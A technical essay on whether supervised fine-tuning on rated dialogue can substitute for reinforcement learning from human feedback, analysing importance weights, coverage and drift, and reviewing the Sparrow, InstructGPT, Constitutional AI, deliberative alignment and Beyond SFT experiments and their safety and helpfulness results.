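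The equality also holds only for on-policy replies. After the first update, the stored replies come from an older version of the model. Corrêa and colleagues show that if a fraction λ of the accepted data comes from another model π_old, SFT acts like REINFORCE with the effective reward

$$R_{\mathrm{eff}}(x,y) \propto (1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

on accepted replies (up to a constant that depends on how often each model's replies pass). The ratio is an *importance weight*, a correction for sampling from the wrong model. If an old model wrote a reply with probability 0.3 and the current model would write it with probability 0.03, its weight is 10. REINFORCE would rarely come across this reply, whereas SFT trains on it as often as it appears in the data.

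*GFT* (2026) considers the extreme case of one fixed example per prompt. In this case, SFT matches on-policy reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for reproducing the example exactly and an importance weight of 1/π(y|x), the inverse of the model's probability of writing that reply. If the model would write a long reply once in a billion attempts, the weight is a billion. Training a model on its own recent replies avoids such large weights, which is one advantage of rated model dialogue over human demonstrations.

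### A floor that falls away

For a model that trains repeatedly on one fixed dataset, Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, use an older result from reinforcement learning to show what SFT still guarantees. They first write the policy's average reward as an average over the source's replies, using importance weights. They then use the fact that z ≥ 1 + log z for any positive number z:

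$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}R(x,y)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[R(x,y)\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

When rewards are either 0 or 1, the SFT objective multiplied by the source's acceptance rate, plus a constant, is a lower bound on the policy's average reward. Lowering the SFT loss therefore raises this bound. The bound equals the true average reward when the policy is identical to the source, and usually falls further below it as the policy moves away from the source.

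In the savings example, suppose the filter rejects only C. A policy that gives A 95% of the time and B 5% of the time never gives C, so it gets the maximum reward of 1, but its floor is about −0.14. The ideal SFT policy gives A 29% of the time and B 71% of the time, and has the same reward but a floor of about 0.95. SFT strongly favours this policy because it is closer to the source. That is useful if variety matters and B is a reasonable reply, but it limits the quality of the model's replies if B is merely tolerable.

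Qin and Springenberg use two levers to illustrate what this training leaves out. The left lever pays out half the time and the right one always does. The data source pulls each equally often, so its successful pulls include twice as many from the right lever as from the left. A model trained on these successes pulls the right lever two thirds of the time and wins with probability 5/6, although always pulling the right lever would win every time. The missing information is in the failures, which all came from the left lever. In dialogue, the left lever might be a kind of joke that raters accept half the time.

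They propose giving each example an importance weight that grows when the model being trained assigns the example a higher probability than the source did. In the lever example, this gradually moves all the probability to the right lever. Collapsing onto one action happens to be correct here, but they limit the weights in practice to guard against it. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked solutions and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Plain SFT on these solutions had reached 56.7%, and the weighted version reached 66.7%, a difference of three problems out of 30. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reports a smaller benefit, with an average across five mathematics benchmarks of 31.86 with the weights and 30.28 without. The weights may recover some of what filtering loses, but these results don't show that they would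 improve dialogue.

A simpler change is to keep the grades and use them as weights. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) multiplies the log-probability of every turn by the reward of the whole conversation. In the savings example, weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 would give ideal probabilities of 0.44, 0.56 and 0, better than either SFT row in the table. But a poor turn in a highly rated conversation gets the same weight as the good turns around it.

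### Prompts and replies outside the data

The ideal solutions assume that the data cover every dialogue. If no training example resembles dialogue x, the SFT loss doesn't directly constrain the model's answer. The model may still answer well, because training on other dialogues changes the same parameters, but this isn't guaranteed. Reinforcement learning can use prompts without human ratings, as in the third step of InstructGPT, and Mukobi and colleagues consider the reward model the crucial part of RLHF because it extends human judgements to more replies. However, if the reward model scores unfamiliar dialogues inaccurately, training on those scores reinforces the wrong replies.

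Coverage is also a problem within a single dialogue, because if the source almost never writes an excellent reply, there may be none to select. Choosing the best of N replies can make a given reply at most N times as likely, so one with a probability of 0.001 rises to no more than 0.004 when N is four. On-policy reinforcement learning starts with a similar difficulty, since it can only reward replies it samples, but it can sample from the improved model after each small improvement.

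Good average behaviour can hide failures, even on prompts that the training data covers. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) argue in *Every Sample Counts* that constraints on a model's average behaviour can leave serious violations on rare or difficult prompts. They instead set limits for each training prompt, such as a minimum probability of refusing each harmful request and a maximum probability of refusing each harmless one. They allow exceptions but penalize them, so that a few impossible examples don't dominate training. In tests on small language models, this reduced the worst violations and largely preserved performance. Reinforcement learning that maximizes average reward has the same weakness as SFT, so adding a reward model doesn't solve the problem by itself.

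### Little pressure against bad replies

In the three-reply example, SFT eliminates C without training against it. Probabilities must sum to one, so raising A and B to their targets leaves nothing for C. But a real model can write a vast number of replies, and the probability that training adds to the accepted ones can come from any of the others, including harmless replies that nobody sampled. If A and C share many words, training on A can also make C more likely.

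The loss is also not very sensitive to rare violations. If a model matches the ideal proportions of A and B but gives C a probability of 5%, its loss for the whole reply is only −log 0.95, or about 0.05, above the minimum. Differences in wording among good replies can easily change the loss by more than that, so a developer who watches only the SFT loss could miss a violation rate of one in twenty.

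Reinforcement learning algorithms often subtract a *baseline* from the reward, such as the average reward of several replies to the same prompt. Replies below the average then receive a negative weight, and training directly lowers their probability. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes SFT as the case where the baseline is always zero, so every example has the same positive weight. It proposes using the model's current chance of success as the baseline. An example would then have a weight of 0.1 if the model already gets the question right 90% of the time, and 0.9 if it gets it right 10% of the time.

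Training against bad replies can damage a model's other behaviour, because the log-probability of a bad reply can fall without limit, whereas the probability of a good one cannot exceed one. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes this as a catastrophic failure that removing the negative examples avoids. Without those examples, however, the policy stays closer to the source and can improve less before it needs new samples. SFT on good replies is therefore a cautious choice, and it is stable partly because it ignores the bad ones.

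### Dialogues that drift

During SFT, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens in the example. In use, it continues from its own tokens, including its mistakes. Kempner Institute's *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* points out that SFT never evaluates the model on its own output and so cannot directly correct the drift that builds up over a long reply. If each turn had an independent 2% chance of taking a conversation outside what the training data covers, about 18% of conversations would have left it within ten turns.

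Rated model dialogue should suffer less from this than human-written examples, because models also wrote the earlier turns. But selection changes those turns. In Sparrow's preference task, the history consisted of chosen replies, while a deployed SFT model without reranking continues from its own first attempts. The probing filter also removed any later turn in which the agent admitted breaking a rule and corrected itself.

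It is uncertain how much this drift explains. *Why do we need RLHF*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that the drift's connection with poor instruction-following is not obvious and that few studies have examined it. The post cites one experiment in which a smaller model learned to follow instructions better when its training included its own output. Swamy and colleagues question the usual argument for practice, that a learner sees its mistakes and learns to recover from them, because a language model normally can't delete a token it has written. A dialogue agent can still apologise and correct itself in a later sentence, so practice may help more in conversation than in a task with one short answer.

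### One pass or several

A single round of selection uses only the source's replies. The developer can instead repeat the process, each time fine-tuning on the better of two replies and then sampling new ones from the improved model. The ideal probabilities of A, B and C become 0.59, 0.40 and 0.01 after the second round, and 0.83, 0.17 and less than 0.0001 after the third, which is close to the RLHF result for A and B. Each round requires new judgements from people or a reward model, so a reward model becomes attractive even to a developer who prefers the SFT loss.

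Repeating the filter would change nothing in this example, because once C has gone, every new sample passes and the proportions of A and B stay the same. Corrêa and colleagues nevertheless found large gains from repeated filtering, because their model learned from easy problems how to solve harder ones. They gave a 4-billion-parameter model 1,000 puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks, used a program to check the solutions, and trained the model on the correct ones, keeping only the shortest when a puzzle had several. The model solved 52 puzzles on average before training, about 110 after one round and 154 after five. Five rounds without selection brought it only to about 79, even though the last round used more than ten times as many examples. Repeated selection by human raters would probably be less reliable, because raters can make mistakes of taste that a program checking solutions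 does not.

### Is judging easier than producing?

None of this fully explains why a reward model should help when it learns from the same ratings as the policy. Swamy and colleagues prove that it doesn't help under ideal conditions, where the reward model and the policy can express the same set of judgements and training finds the best solution for each. Fitting a reward model and optimising the policy against it then gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons. The direct method in this proof uses losing replies as well as winners, so it has more information than SFT on winners alone.

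Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise forum posts, using the loss from direct preference optimization throughout so that only the data differed. The "offline" model trained on the original comparisons. For the "online" model, they sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. At 1.4 billion parameters, the offline model won 49.7% of comparisons and the online model won 56.1%. At twice that size, the rates were 54.9% and 60.8%. Both models trained on losing summaries as well as winning ones, so a lack of losing examples cannot explain the difference. SFT on winning replies may therefore lack something besides the losing replies.

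Swamy and colleagues attribute the gap to judging being easier than producing, and use a maze as one illustration. Judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A model may learn the simple check from a limited number of comparisons but remain uncertain about many junctions, so direct training may settle on a policy that fits the comparisons only by accident.

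Several results fit this account. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summary nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, so judging seems to require less capacity than producing. Adding prompts labelled by the reward model nearly tripled the data but barely helped, so it is less likely that the gain came simply from more training examples. Swamy and colleagues also tested in two ways whether the advantage disappears when judging is as hard as producing.

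In one test, the models wrote two-word summaries, which are easy to produce, and online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other test, the score measured word overlap with a hidden human summary, so a perfect judge would need to know that summary and could write it out. Online training changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352.

Both tests support the explanation, but their results also fit others. A model writing a two-word summary has almost no chance to drift away from its training contexts. A reward model that cannot predict a hidden text will give poor feedback, which would make online training useless under almost any theory. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others they considered.

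### Applying the argument to rules

Replies that follow the rules are often easy to produce as well as to judge. A rater can see at once that an agent has claimed to eat a sandwich, and the agent can avoid the mistake by saying that it is a computer program and doesn't eat. A model that refuses every request breaks hardly any rules and needs almost no skill. If rules were all that mattered, a modest set of good examples might be enough to train on.

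Producing a good reply is harder than judging one for two reasons. First, the policy has to follow the rule in many situations. A judge only has to recognise a claim to have a body when one appears, but the policy has to avoid making one whether the user asks about lunch, sore feet or last night's sleep. Each new line of questioning is like another junction in the maze. Second, the reply has to be helpful. In the savings example, it is easy to see that C is financial advice, but writing A requires knowing enough to be useful while staying within the rule.

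Other rules are hard to judge. For example, Sparrow's raters agreed poorly about microaggressions. Spotting a false statement about a drug dose takes much of the same knowledge as giving the correct dose, unless the reply includes evidence the judge can check. A reward model trained on such ratings would have little advantage over the policy, and reinforcement learning could amplify the reward model's errors.

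If Swamy and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning should add most for rules that are easy to check but that users can tempt a model to break in many ways, especially when the model must also be helpful. It should add least when a stock sentence is enough to follow the rule or when raters can't agree on what counts as a violation. The Swamy experiments covered only summaries, so for rules this remains a prediction. To test it, researchers would need to apply SFT and reinforcement learning to the same ratings and measure how often each resulting model breaks each rule.

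## The Sparrow experiment

Glaese and colleagues came close to testing whether SFT can replace reinforcement learning. They trained versions of one language model with each method, using ratings from the same two tasks, and had people judge how helpful each version was and how easily it broke a rule. The version that combined reinforcement learning with reranking did best. But that version had started from the SFT model, so it is hard to tell how good a substitute SFT alone would be.

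### The models

Every version is based on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. The prompted baseline is Chinchilla with a handwritten prompt. *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that the prompt describes a "respectful, polite, and inclusive" agent and includes an example conversation. Glaese and colleagues revised the prompt after seeing how models behaved in evaluations, and they normally prompted the trained models in the same way. The experiment therefore measures what training adds to a carefully revised prompt.

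The SFT model is Chinchilla fine-tuned on the preferred replies and rule-following dialogues described earlier. The reinforcement learning (RL) model is the SFT model trained further against the reward models.

The researchers also tested each model with reranking over eight replies. The system writes four direct answers, then two search queries, and uses the search results to write four more answers. It shows the user the reply with the highest value of

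$$R_{\text{rerank}} = \frac{e^{r_p}}{e^{r_p}+e^{\bar r_p}}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i\right)^{1/n},$$

where r_p is the reply's preference score, r̄_p is the average preference score on validation data, and r_i is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule i. The first factor is 0.5 for an average reply and approaches 1 for a very popular one. The second is the geometric mean of the rule scores.

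This formula penalizes a single violation only lightly. Suppose there are 23 rules, and one reply has a preference score one point above average and a rule score of 0.95 on every rule. Its total is about 0.69. Another reply is two points above average and scores 0.95 on 22 rules but 0.05 on the last, which it almost certainly breaks. Its total is about 0.74, so the system shows this reply instead of the first. The near-certain violation lowers the total by only 12%, because the formula uses the geometric mean of all 23 rule scores.

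Without this reranking, the prompted and SFT models' own output could determine whether a search was run. In the main tests, the RL model always generated one reply with a search and one without, and the reward models' scores determined which was used. Even the simplest RL model in the main comparison therefore used reward models at run time, while the simplest SFT model did not.

### How the reinforcement learning worked

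During reinforcement learning, the model wrote one statement at a time and received a reward at the end of it. For the agent's replies, the reward was

$$R = \frac{r_p - m_p}{s_p} + \frac{\bar r_{\text{rule}} - m_{\text{rule}}}{s_{\text{rule}}} + r_{\text{prog}},$$

where r̄_rule is the average of the rule scores, and m and s are the running mean and standard deviation of each kind of score. The last term comes from a program that rewards valid and concise replies. The researchers rescaled the two learned scores because they had different ranges. This can make a single violation costlier than it is in reranking. If one rule score falls from 0.95 to 0.05, the average over 23 rules falls by about 0.04. If that average normally varies by only 0.02, the rescaled reward falls by two, which cancels out a preference score two standard deviations above the mean.

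Glaese and colleagues trained the policy with advantage actor-critic, which they describe as equivalent to REINFORCE with a baseline. A part of the network called the critic estimates the expected reward, and this estimate is the baseline. The researchers sampled replies by a method that leaves out the least likely tokens, which made the data slightly off-policy, and they did not correct for this. Their diagram of the models shows pretrained Chinchilla's parameters in the reference model. If the diagram matches the training run, the KL penalty kept the policy close to the original language model, whereas in InstructGPT it kept the policy close to the SFT model.

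The model had to continue dialogues from several sources. Some were questions from ELI5, a dataset drawn from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Others were conversations between raters and the agent, some of them adversarial, which the researchers cut off at a random turn. The researchers also prompted Chinchilla to write hostile questions, a practice known as red-teaming.

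The rest came from self-play, in which Sparrow wrote the user's turns as well as its own. If a new statement was valid and its reward was high enough, the program added it to the dialogue, up to 12 statements, and stored the extended dialogue for later training. The user's turns received a preference score but no rule score, because users are allowed to be unpleasant. Self-play gave the policy practice in continuing from its own earlier replies, which ordinary SFT does not provide.

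### Helpfulness and rule-breaking

To measure helpfulness, raters picked the best of three replies to the same dialogue. One came from the model being tested, and the others came from two prompted baselines, one that never searched and one that always did. A model only as good as the baselines would win about a third of the time. Glaese and colleagues used three replies because raters who see only two might habitually choose the one with evidence, or the one without, instead of evaluating both carefully.

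The dialogues started from 200 opening turns. Half were ELI5 questions, and half came from conversations in which people had asked Sparrow factual questions. The preference rate therefore mainly measures how well a model answers questions, and may not carry over to more personal conversations, such as one about a bad day at work.

To measure rule-following, the researchers used the probing task with 18 of the rules. They dropped the "unsure" judgements and reduced the rest to "break" or "follow". They rotated the models among the participants, which helps make the comparison fair, but the models did not face identical questions because a participant who receives a polite refusal will try something else. The violation rate reflects deliberate attacks, so it should be much higher than the rate in ordinary use.

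Because a model can avoid violations by refusing everything, Glaese and colleagues judge each model on both measures together.

Sparrow, the RL model with reranking over eight replies, broke the targeted rule in 8% of probing conversations. Google DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) reports that the original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often, which would be about 24%. *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot* puts the rate at 20%. Glaese and colleagues plot the original model's rate on a chart but don't state it in their text, which may explain the difference. Training and reranking together prevented between 60% and 67% of the violations.

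Glaese and colleagues also plot the SFT model's preference and violation rates without stating the numbers, so the written results don't show exactly where it falls between the baseline and Sparrow. They report that SFT and RL both reduced violations compared with the prompted baselines, which means SFT made the model harder to trick without any reward model. Reranking raised the preference rates of the prompted, SFT and RL models, and RL with reranking over eight replies had the best preference and violation rates.

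Glaese and colleagues list five rules on which their methods failed to reduce harm: those against stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. This partly fits the prediction that reinforcement learning should help least when raters can't agree on what counts as a violation, since raters disagreed about microaggressions. But insults should be easier to recognise, and the researchers had collected less data on all five rules, which might be enough to explain the result. They also blame search, because Sparrow often found convincing web pages that supported medical claims or stereotypes, including posts on forums, which they had not blocked. For legal advice there was little room to improve, because violations had been rare even during data collection.

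### Answers with evidence

Glaese and colleagues give exact figures for the SFT model on one measure. When a model answered a factual question and showed evidence, raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the evidence supported it. The table gives the share of these answers that passed both tests, and how often the model showed evidence on turns that needed it. It also gives the product of these two rates, which estimates how often a factual question received a plausible answer with good evidence.

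| Model | Showed evidence when needed | Supported and plausible | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, chooses when to search | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Prompted, always searches | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Prompted, best of 8 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| SFT, chooses when to search | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| SFT, best of 8 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| RL, best of 2 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| RL, best of 8 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

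SFT alone did worse than prompting. When both models chose for themselves when to search, 57% of the SFT model's answers with evidence passed, compared with 70% of the prompted model's. These rates come from 286 and 174 answers, and the gap is nearly three standard errors wide, so it is unlikely to be chance. (The paper labels its margins as 90% intervals, but the printed values equal one standard error. True 90% intervals would be about 1.6 times as wide.)

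Part of the explanation may be that the SFT model searched more often. A model that shows evidence only for easy questions, such as the height of a famous tower, will have a higher pass rate than one that also shows it for hard ones. The products for the two models, 0.48 and 0.49, are almost the same, which suggests that the SFT model found evidence for more questions but used it less well. This can't be the full explanation, though, because the prompted model that searched on every turn could not avoid hard questions, and 61% of its answers still passed.

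The rule for selecting SFT data may also have contributed. It did not use the raters' judgements about evidence, so a fluent answer containing claims its source did not support could become a training target, whereas the reward model could learn to give such an answer a lower score.

Reranking over eight replies raised the SFT model's pass rate from 57% to 76%, and the difference from Sparrow's 78% is well within the margin of error. The reranked SFT model scores slightly higher than Sparrow on the product of the two rates because it showed evidence more often, but that isn't necessarily an advantage. When raters had wanted evidence and Sparrow had not shown any, they changed their minds about half the time after reading its reply. In some of the other cases, Sparrow had correctly declined to answer a medical question.

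However, reranking requires the reward models that SFT was meant to make unnecessary, so a developer who uses it avoids only the reinforcement learning. Reranking also helped less without fine-tuning. The prompted model reached only 71% with the same eight tries, against 76% for the SFT model, although that gap could be chance. SFT may have made good answers more common among the samples without making a typical first answer better.

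Sparrow's answers were plausible and supported by evidence 78% of the time, counting only the answers for which it showed evidence. DeepMind's announcement describes this figure as how often Sparrow does so "when asked a factual question", but the rate was about 66% over all the turns where raters wanted evidence. The rate also depends on the test. On a set of single ELI5 questions, the RL model with four replies and compulsory search reached 54%.

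A supported and plausible answer can still be false, since a web page can be wrong. Some of the researchers separately checked facts in 200 conversations, half with the prompted baseline and half with Sparrow. They did not include the SFT model, so this check provides no evidence on whether SFT makes a model more accurate.

### What happens without the rule reward

In another experiment, Glaese and colleagues trained several RL models, varying the rewards and the dialogues the models had to continue. They turned off search and reranking, and started every model from Chinchilla instead of the SFT model. When they rewarded only preference, raters chose the model's replies much more often than the prompted baseline's, but the model also broke more rules.

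One would expect this if raters like some replies that break the rules. An agent that says it loved its holiday in Spain may seem friendlier than one that explains that it can't travel. Glaese and colleagues note that Bai and colleagues found a similar tension between helpfulness and harmlessness in an assistant at Anthropic. SFT could have the same problem. A model fine-tuned only on preferred replies, without the probing dialogues, might also become more popular with raters but break the rules more often. The Sparrow researchers did not report results for such a model.

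Adding the rule reward lowered the violation rate, as did adding red-team dialogues from people and models to the training contexts. The model with both had the fewest violations, and raters still preferred it to the baseline by a substantial margin. The contexts therefore had an effect separate from that of the reward. A model trained only on sincere questions about science has few chances to learn how to respond when someone tries to make it claim to have a body.

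These results show that reinforcement learning without a supervised stage could improve on prompting. Glaese and colleagues included no SFT model in this experiment, so it doesn't test whether reinforcement learning would have beaten SFT from the same starting point.

### Bias

The training also increased some forms of bias. Winogender tests whether a model's interpretation of pronouns reflects gender stereotypes about occupations. Scores range from −1, if every reply goes against a stereotype, to 1, if every reply reinforces one, and 0 means the replies are balanced. The score rose from 0.06 for the prompted model to 0.10 for the RL model. If every reply either reinforced or went against a stereotype, stereotyped replies would have risen only slightly, from 53% to 55%.

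BBQ is a set of questions about social groups. Some are ambiguous, meaning the text doesn't contain the answer. For example, the text might mention an older and a younger job applicant and ask which is bad with computers. The correct response is that there is no way to know. On the ambiguous questions, the bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10.

Sparrow had a rule against stereotypes, but such rules apply to individual statements. If an agent writes a hundred stories about nurses and every nurse is a woman, a rater who reads only one story has no reason to object. Glaese and colleagues call such patterns distributional harms and acknowledge that their methods address only harms visible in a single instance. The SFT filter has the same limitation because raters judge one reply or one dialogue at a time.

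Glaese and colleagues report the SFT model's bias in an appendix table, but their discussion compares only the prompted model with the RL model, which had gone through SFT first. A rise in bias between those two could have begun during supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused all of it.

### SFT against SFT plus reinforcement learning

The main experiment has the same problem, because its RL model received all the SFT model's training and then a second round. The results support the claim that adding reinforcement learning and reranking to SFT improved the agent. They don't show that reinforcement learning alone would beat SFT alone, or that another round of SFT wouldn't have produced a similar gain.

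In the second round, the RL model also trained on new dialogues, which included ELI5 questions, hostile questions written by a model, and its own conversations. In the smaller experiment, red-team dialogues had already reduced violations, so they could account for some of Sparrow's advantage under probing. The ELI5 questions could have helped with the preference measure, because half of the opening turns in that measure came from the same dataset. A developer could use these contexts for SFT too, by sampling replies to them and asking people to rate the replies.

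A reward model makes it possible to use losing replies and unrated contexts in training, so excluding those data from the comparison would be unfair to reinforcement learning. But the winning replies in the extra comparisons from GopherCite could also have served as SFT examples, and Glaese and colleagues don't mention using them that way.

On the other hand, SFT may have looked better than it would on its own if its training targets included replies from earlier versions of Sparrow trained with reinforcement learning. A project that never trained a reward model would not have had those replies. It is hard to say whether this outweighs the RL model's advantages.

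A cleaner experiment would start two copies of Chinchilla from the same checkpoint, give them the same ratings and dialogue contexts, and train one by SFT and the other by reinforcement learning. It would test both with and without reranking. To separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the training algorithm, it could also train a third copy by SFT on new replies that the reward model scored highly. Glaese and colleagues ran parts of this design, but never all of it on one set of measures.

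The contribution of each training stage may also have changed since 2022. Google DeepMind reported in 2026 that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and SFT, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning, but it did not extend this claim to other model families.

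## Later comparisons of the two routes

Sparrow's SFT model learned from replies that people had rated. In most other comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning, people or a teacher model wrote the SFT replies, so the results apply only indirectly to rated dialogue. The results also conflict, because reinforcement learning clearly improved the early assistants but seems to have changed safety behaviour very little in Google's Gemini models.

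### Reinforcement learning added to SFT

Ouyang and colleagues compared the stages of InstructGPT some months before the Sparrow paper appeared. Raters compared each model's output with that of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which was trained on replies written by contractors. The prompts came from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. The models trained with PPO did best, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with a good prompt, and plain GPT-3. The ranking was similar with raters who had produced none of the training data, so PPO had not only fitted the model to the preferences of the people who produced that data.

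The reinforcement learning stage used much more compute than SFT but far less than pretraining. Training the largest SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second), training the final InstructGPT model took 60, and pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640. These figures do not include the contractors' labour.

SFT would have looked much worse with other data. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks with written instructions, using about a million examples from each. On customers' prompts, these models were only about as good as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, and worse than the model trained on the contractors' far smaller set of demonstrations. They suggest that public tasks favour short answers that are easy to mark, while about 57% of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing.

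In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) built an assistant at Anthropic without human labels for harm. They started with a model trained with RLHF for helpfulness but not harmlessness, and gave it prompts that invite harmful replies. If the prompt asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, the model might name a hacking app. The researchers then told it to criticise its reply according to a written principle and rewrite it. The new reply might explain that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. They repeated the criticism and rewriting four times per prompt, each time using a principle from a list of 16, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten replies.

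This SFT set contained about a million replies, with four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts and two ordinary helpful replies to each of 135,296 others. A teacher model already trained with RLHF generated all of them, and nobody rated them individually.

In the second stage, the SFT model wrote pairs of replies to the harmful prompts, and another language model picked the less harmful of each pair, again using the principles. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness, then used it to train the SFT model further with reinforcement learning.

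Crowdworkers compared the models by talking to two at once and choosing the better reply at each turn. Bai and colleagues calculated Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players, from 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. The SFT model was more helpful and more harmless than the pretrained model. It was less helpful than both RLHF models, one trained only for helpfulness and the other for helpfulness and harmlessness, and its harmlessness fell between theirs. After the reinforcement learning stage, the constitutional model was significantly more harmless than its SFT version and both RLHF models.

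The crowdworkers' instructions favoured the constitutional models over the RLHF model trained for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues told them to choose a reply that explained its objection over an equally harmless one that dodged the question. The RLHF model had learned from older comparisons that often rewarded dodging. This bias affects the gap between the constitutional and RLHF models more than the gap between the SFT and reinforcement learning versions of the constitutional model.

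That second comparison has the same weakness as the Sparrow one, because the reinforcement learning model had more training than the SFT model. Its training included about 965,000 additional prompts, and its reward model used human helpfulness comparisons that the SFT stage did not use directly.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a later version of this two-stage design for the o-series, models that write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI first trained such a model to be helpful, without safety data. It then put the relevant safety rules in the model's prompt, had the model reason about them and answer, and deleted the rules from the prompt. SFT on these examples taught the model to recall the rules without being shown them. In the reinforcement learning stage, a reward model with access to the rules scored the answers.

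The same reward model had already filtered the SFT data. OpenAI's SFT stage therefore resembles training on highly rated dialogue, with a model as the rater, but it still requires building a reward model.

*Deliberative Alignment* tests the two stages separately in an *ablation*, an experiment that removes part of a method to find out what that part contributes. The paper's introduction, reprinted with a Chinese translation in *LLMs之o3*, reports that supervising the reasoning gave the model a "strong prior" and that reinforcement learning refined its safety reasoning. In other words, SFT had already taught the model to consult the rules. The introduction gives no figures for this result, and OpenAI's main comparisons with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro use the finished o1 model. They show that the whole method worked well, but not how close SFT alone came.

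Other developers can use the SFT stage to transfer safety reasoning from a strong model, the teacher, to a weaker one. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) compares several teachers and finds that the larger ones wrote fewer harmful replies to the training prompts. When SFT gives poor results, the choice of teacher may therefore be the cause.

### SFT data that suit one model better than another

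Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Beyond SFT*. They started SFT and reinforcement learning from the same models, so the reinforcement learning version did not inherit the SFT version's training. They studied small reasoning models, which can be surprisingly unsafe. On questions about deception, for example, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 0.35 for safety, while an ordinary assistant of the same size scored 0.91.

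The SFT runs used three published datasets of safety prompts with written-out reasoning. The best, STAR-1, has about a thousand examples based on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The reinforcement learning runs used the STAR-1 prompts, but the model wrote its own replies and an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model scored them. The comparison also included contrastive pivot optimization (CPO), which trains on pairs of safe and unsafe reasoning from R2D-R1, another of the three datasets.

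The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. AttaQ and AIR-Bench are safety tests scored from 0 to 1. The reasoning column gives the plain average, in percent, of the four scores that Jia and colleagues report on mathematics and science tests.

| Training | R1-Distill: AttaQ | AIR-Bench | Reasoning | Qwen3: AttaQ | AIR-Bench | Reasoning |
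|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 54.5 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 67.7 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 52.7 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 64.7 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 50.6 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 59.9 |
| CPO on R2D-R1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 52.0 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 64.9 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 54.5 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 68.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 55.9 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 68.5 |

Reinforcement learning gave the best safety scores on both models, but scores varied much more among the SFT datasets than between reinforcement learning and the best dataset. Testing only SafeChain would have made SFT look ineffective, since it didn't improve one model's safety and made the other less safe. STAR-1 achieved 95% of reinforcement learning's gain on AttaQ and 83% on AIR-Bench for R1-Distill, and a little over 60% on both tests for Qwen3.

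The benefit of a good dataset also depends on the model. Jia and colleagues tried STAR-1 on a third model, IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, which has a different architecture and different pretraining data. Its AttaQ score rose by only 0.02, compared with 0.39 for R1-Distill. Granite started with a higher score and so had less room to improve, but R1-Distill still ended with a higher score than Granite. The researchers suspected that text from DeepSeek-R1 suited a model already trained on such text. To check, they took the 60% of tokens in each STAR-1 example to which a model assigned the lowest probabilities, and averaged their log-probabilities. The average was lower for Granite than for R1-Distill.

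This is the off-policy problem again. Another model wrote the examples, so fine-tuning Granite on them teaches it that model's style as well as safer behavior, and the loss doesn't distinguish between the two. Using dialogue that Granite wrote itself and people then rated would avoid much of the mismatch. Reinforcement learning also avoids much of it, and scored higher than SFT on Granite in most categories of harm.

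Jia and colleagues conclude that SFT weakens reasoning, and the results for two of the datasets support this. SFT on R2D-R1 reduced Qwen3's score on AIME 2024 from 74.2% to 60.1%. STAR-1 is an exception. SFT on it lowered R1-Distill's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, by 1.7 points, but the average score over the four tests stayed the same for R1-Distill and rose slightly for Qwen3. On Qwen3, reinforcement learning rather than SFT on STAR-1 lowered the GPQA-Diamond score, by 1.2 points.

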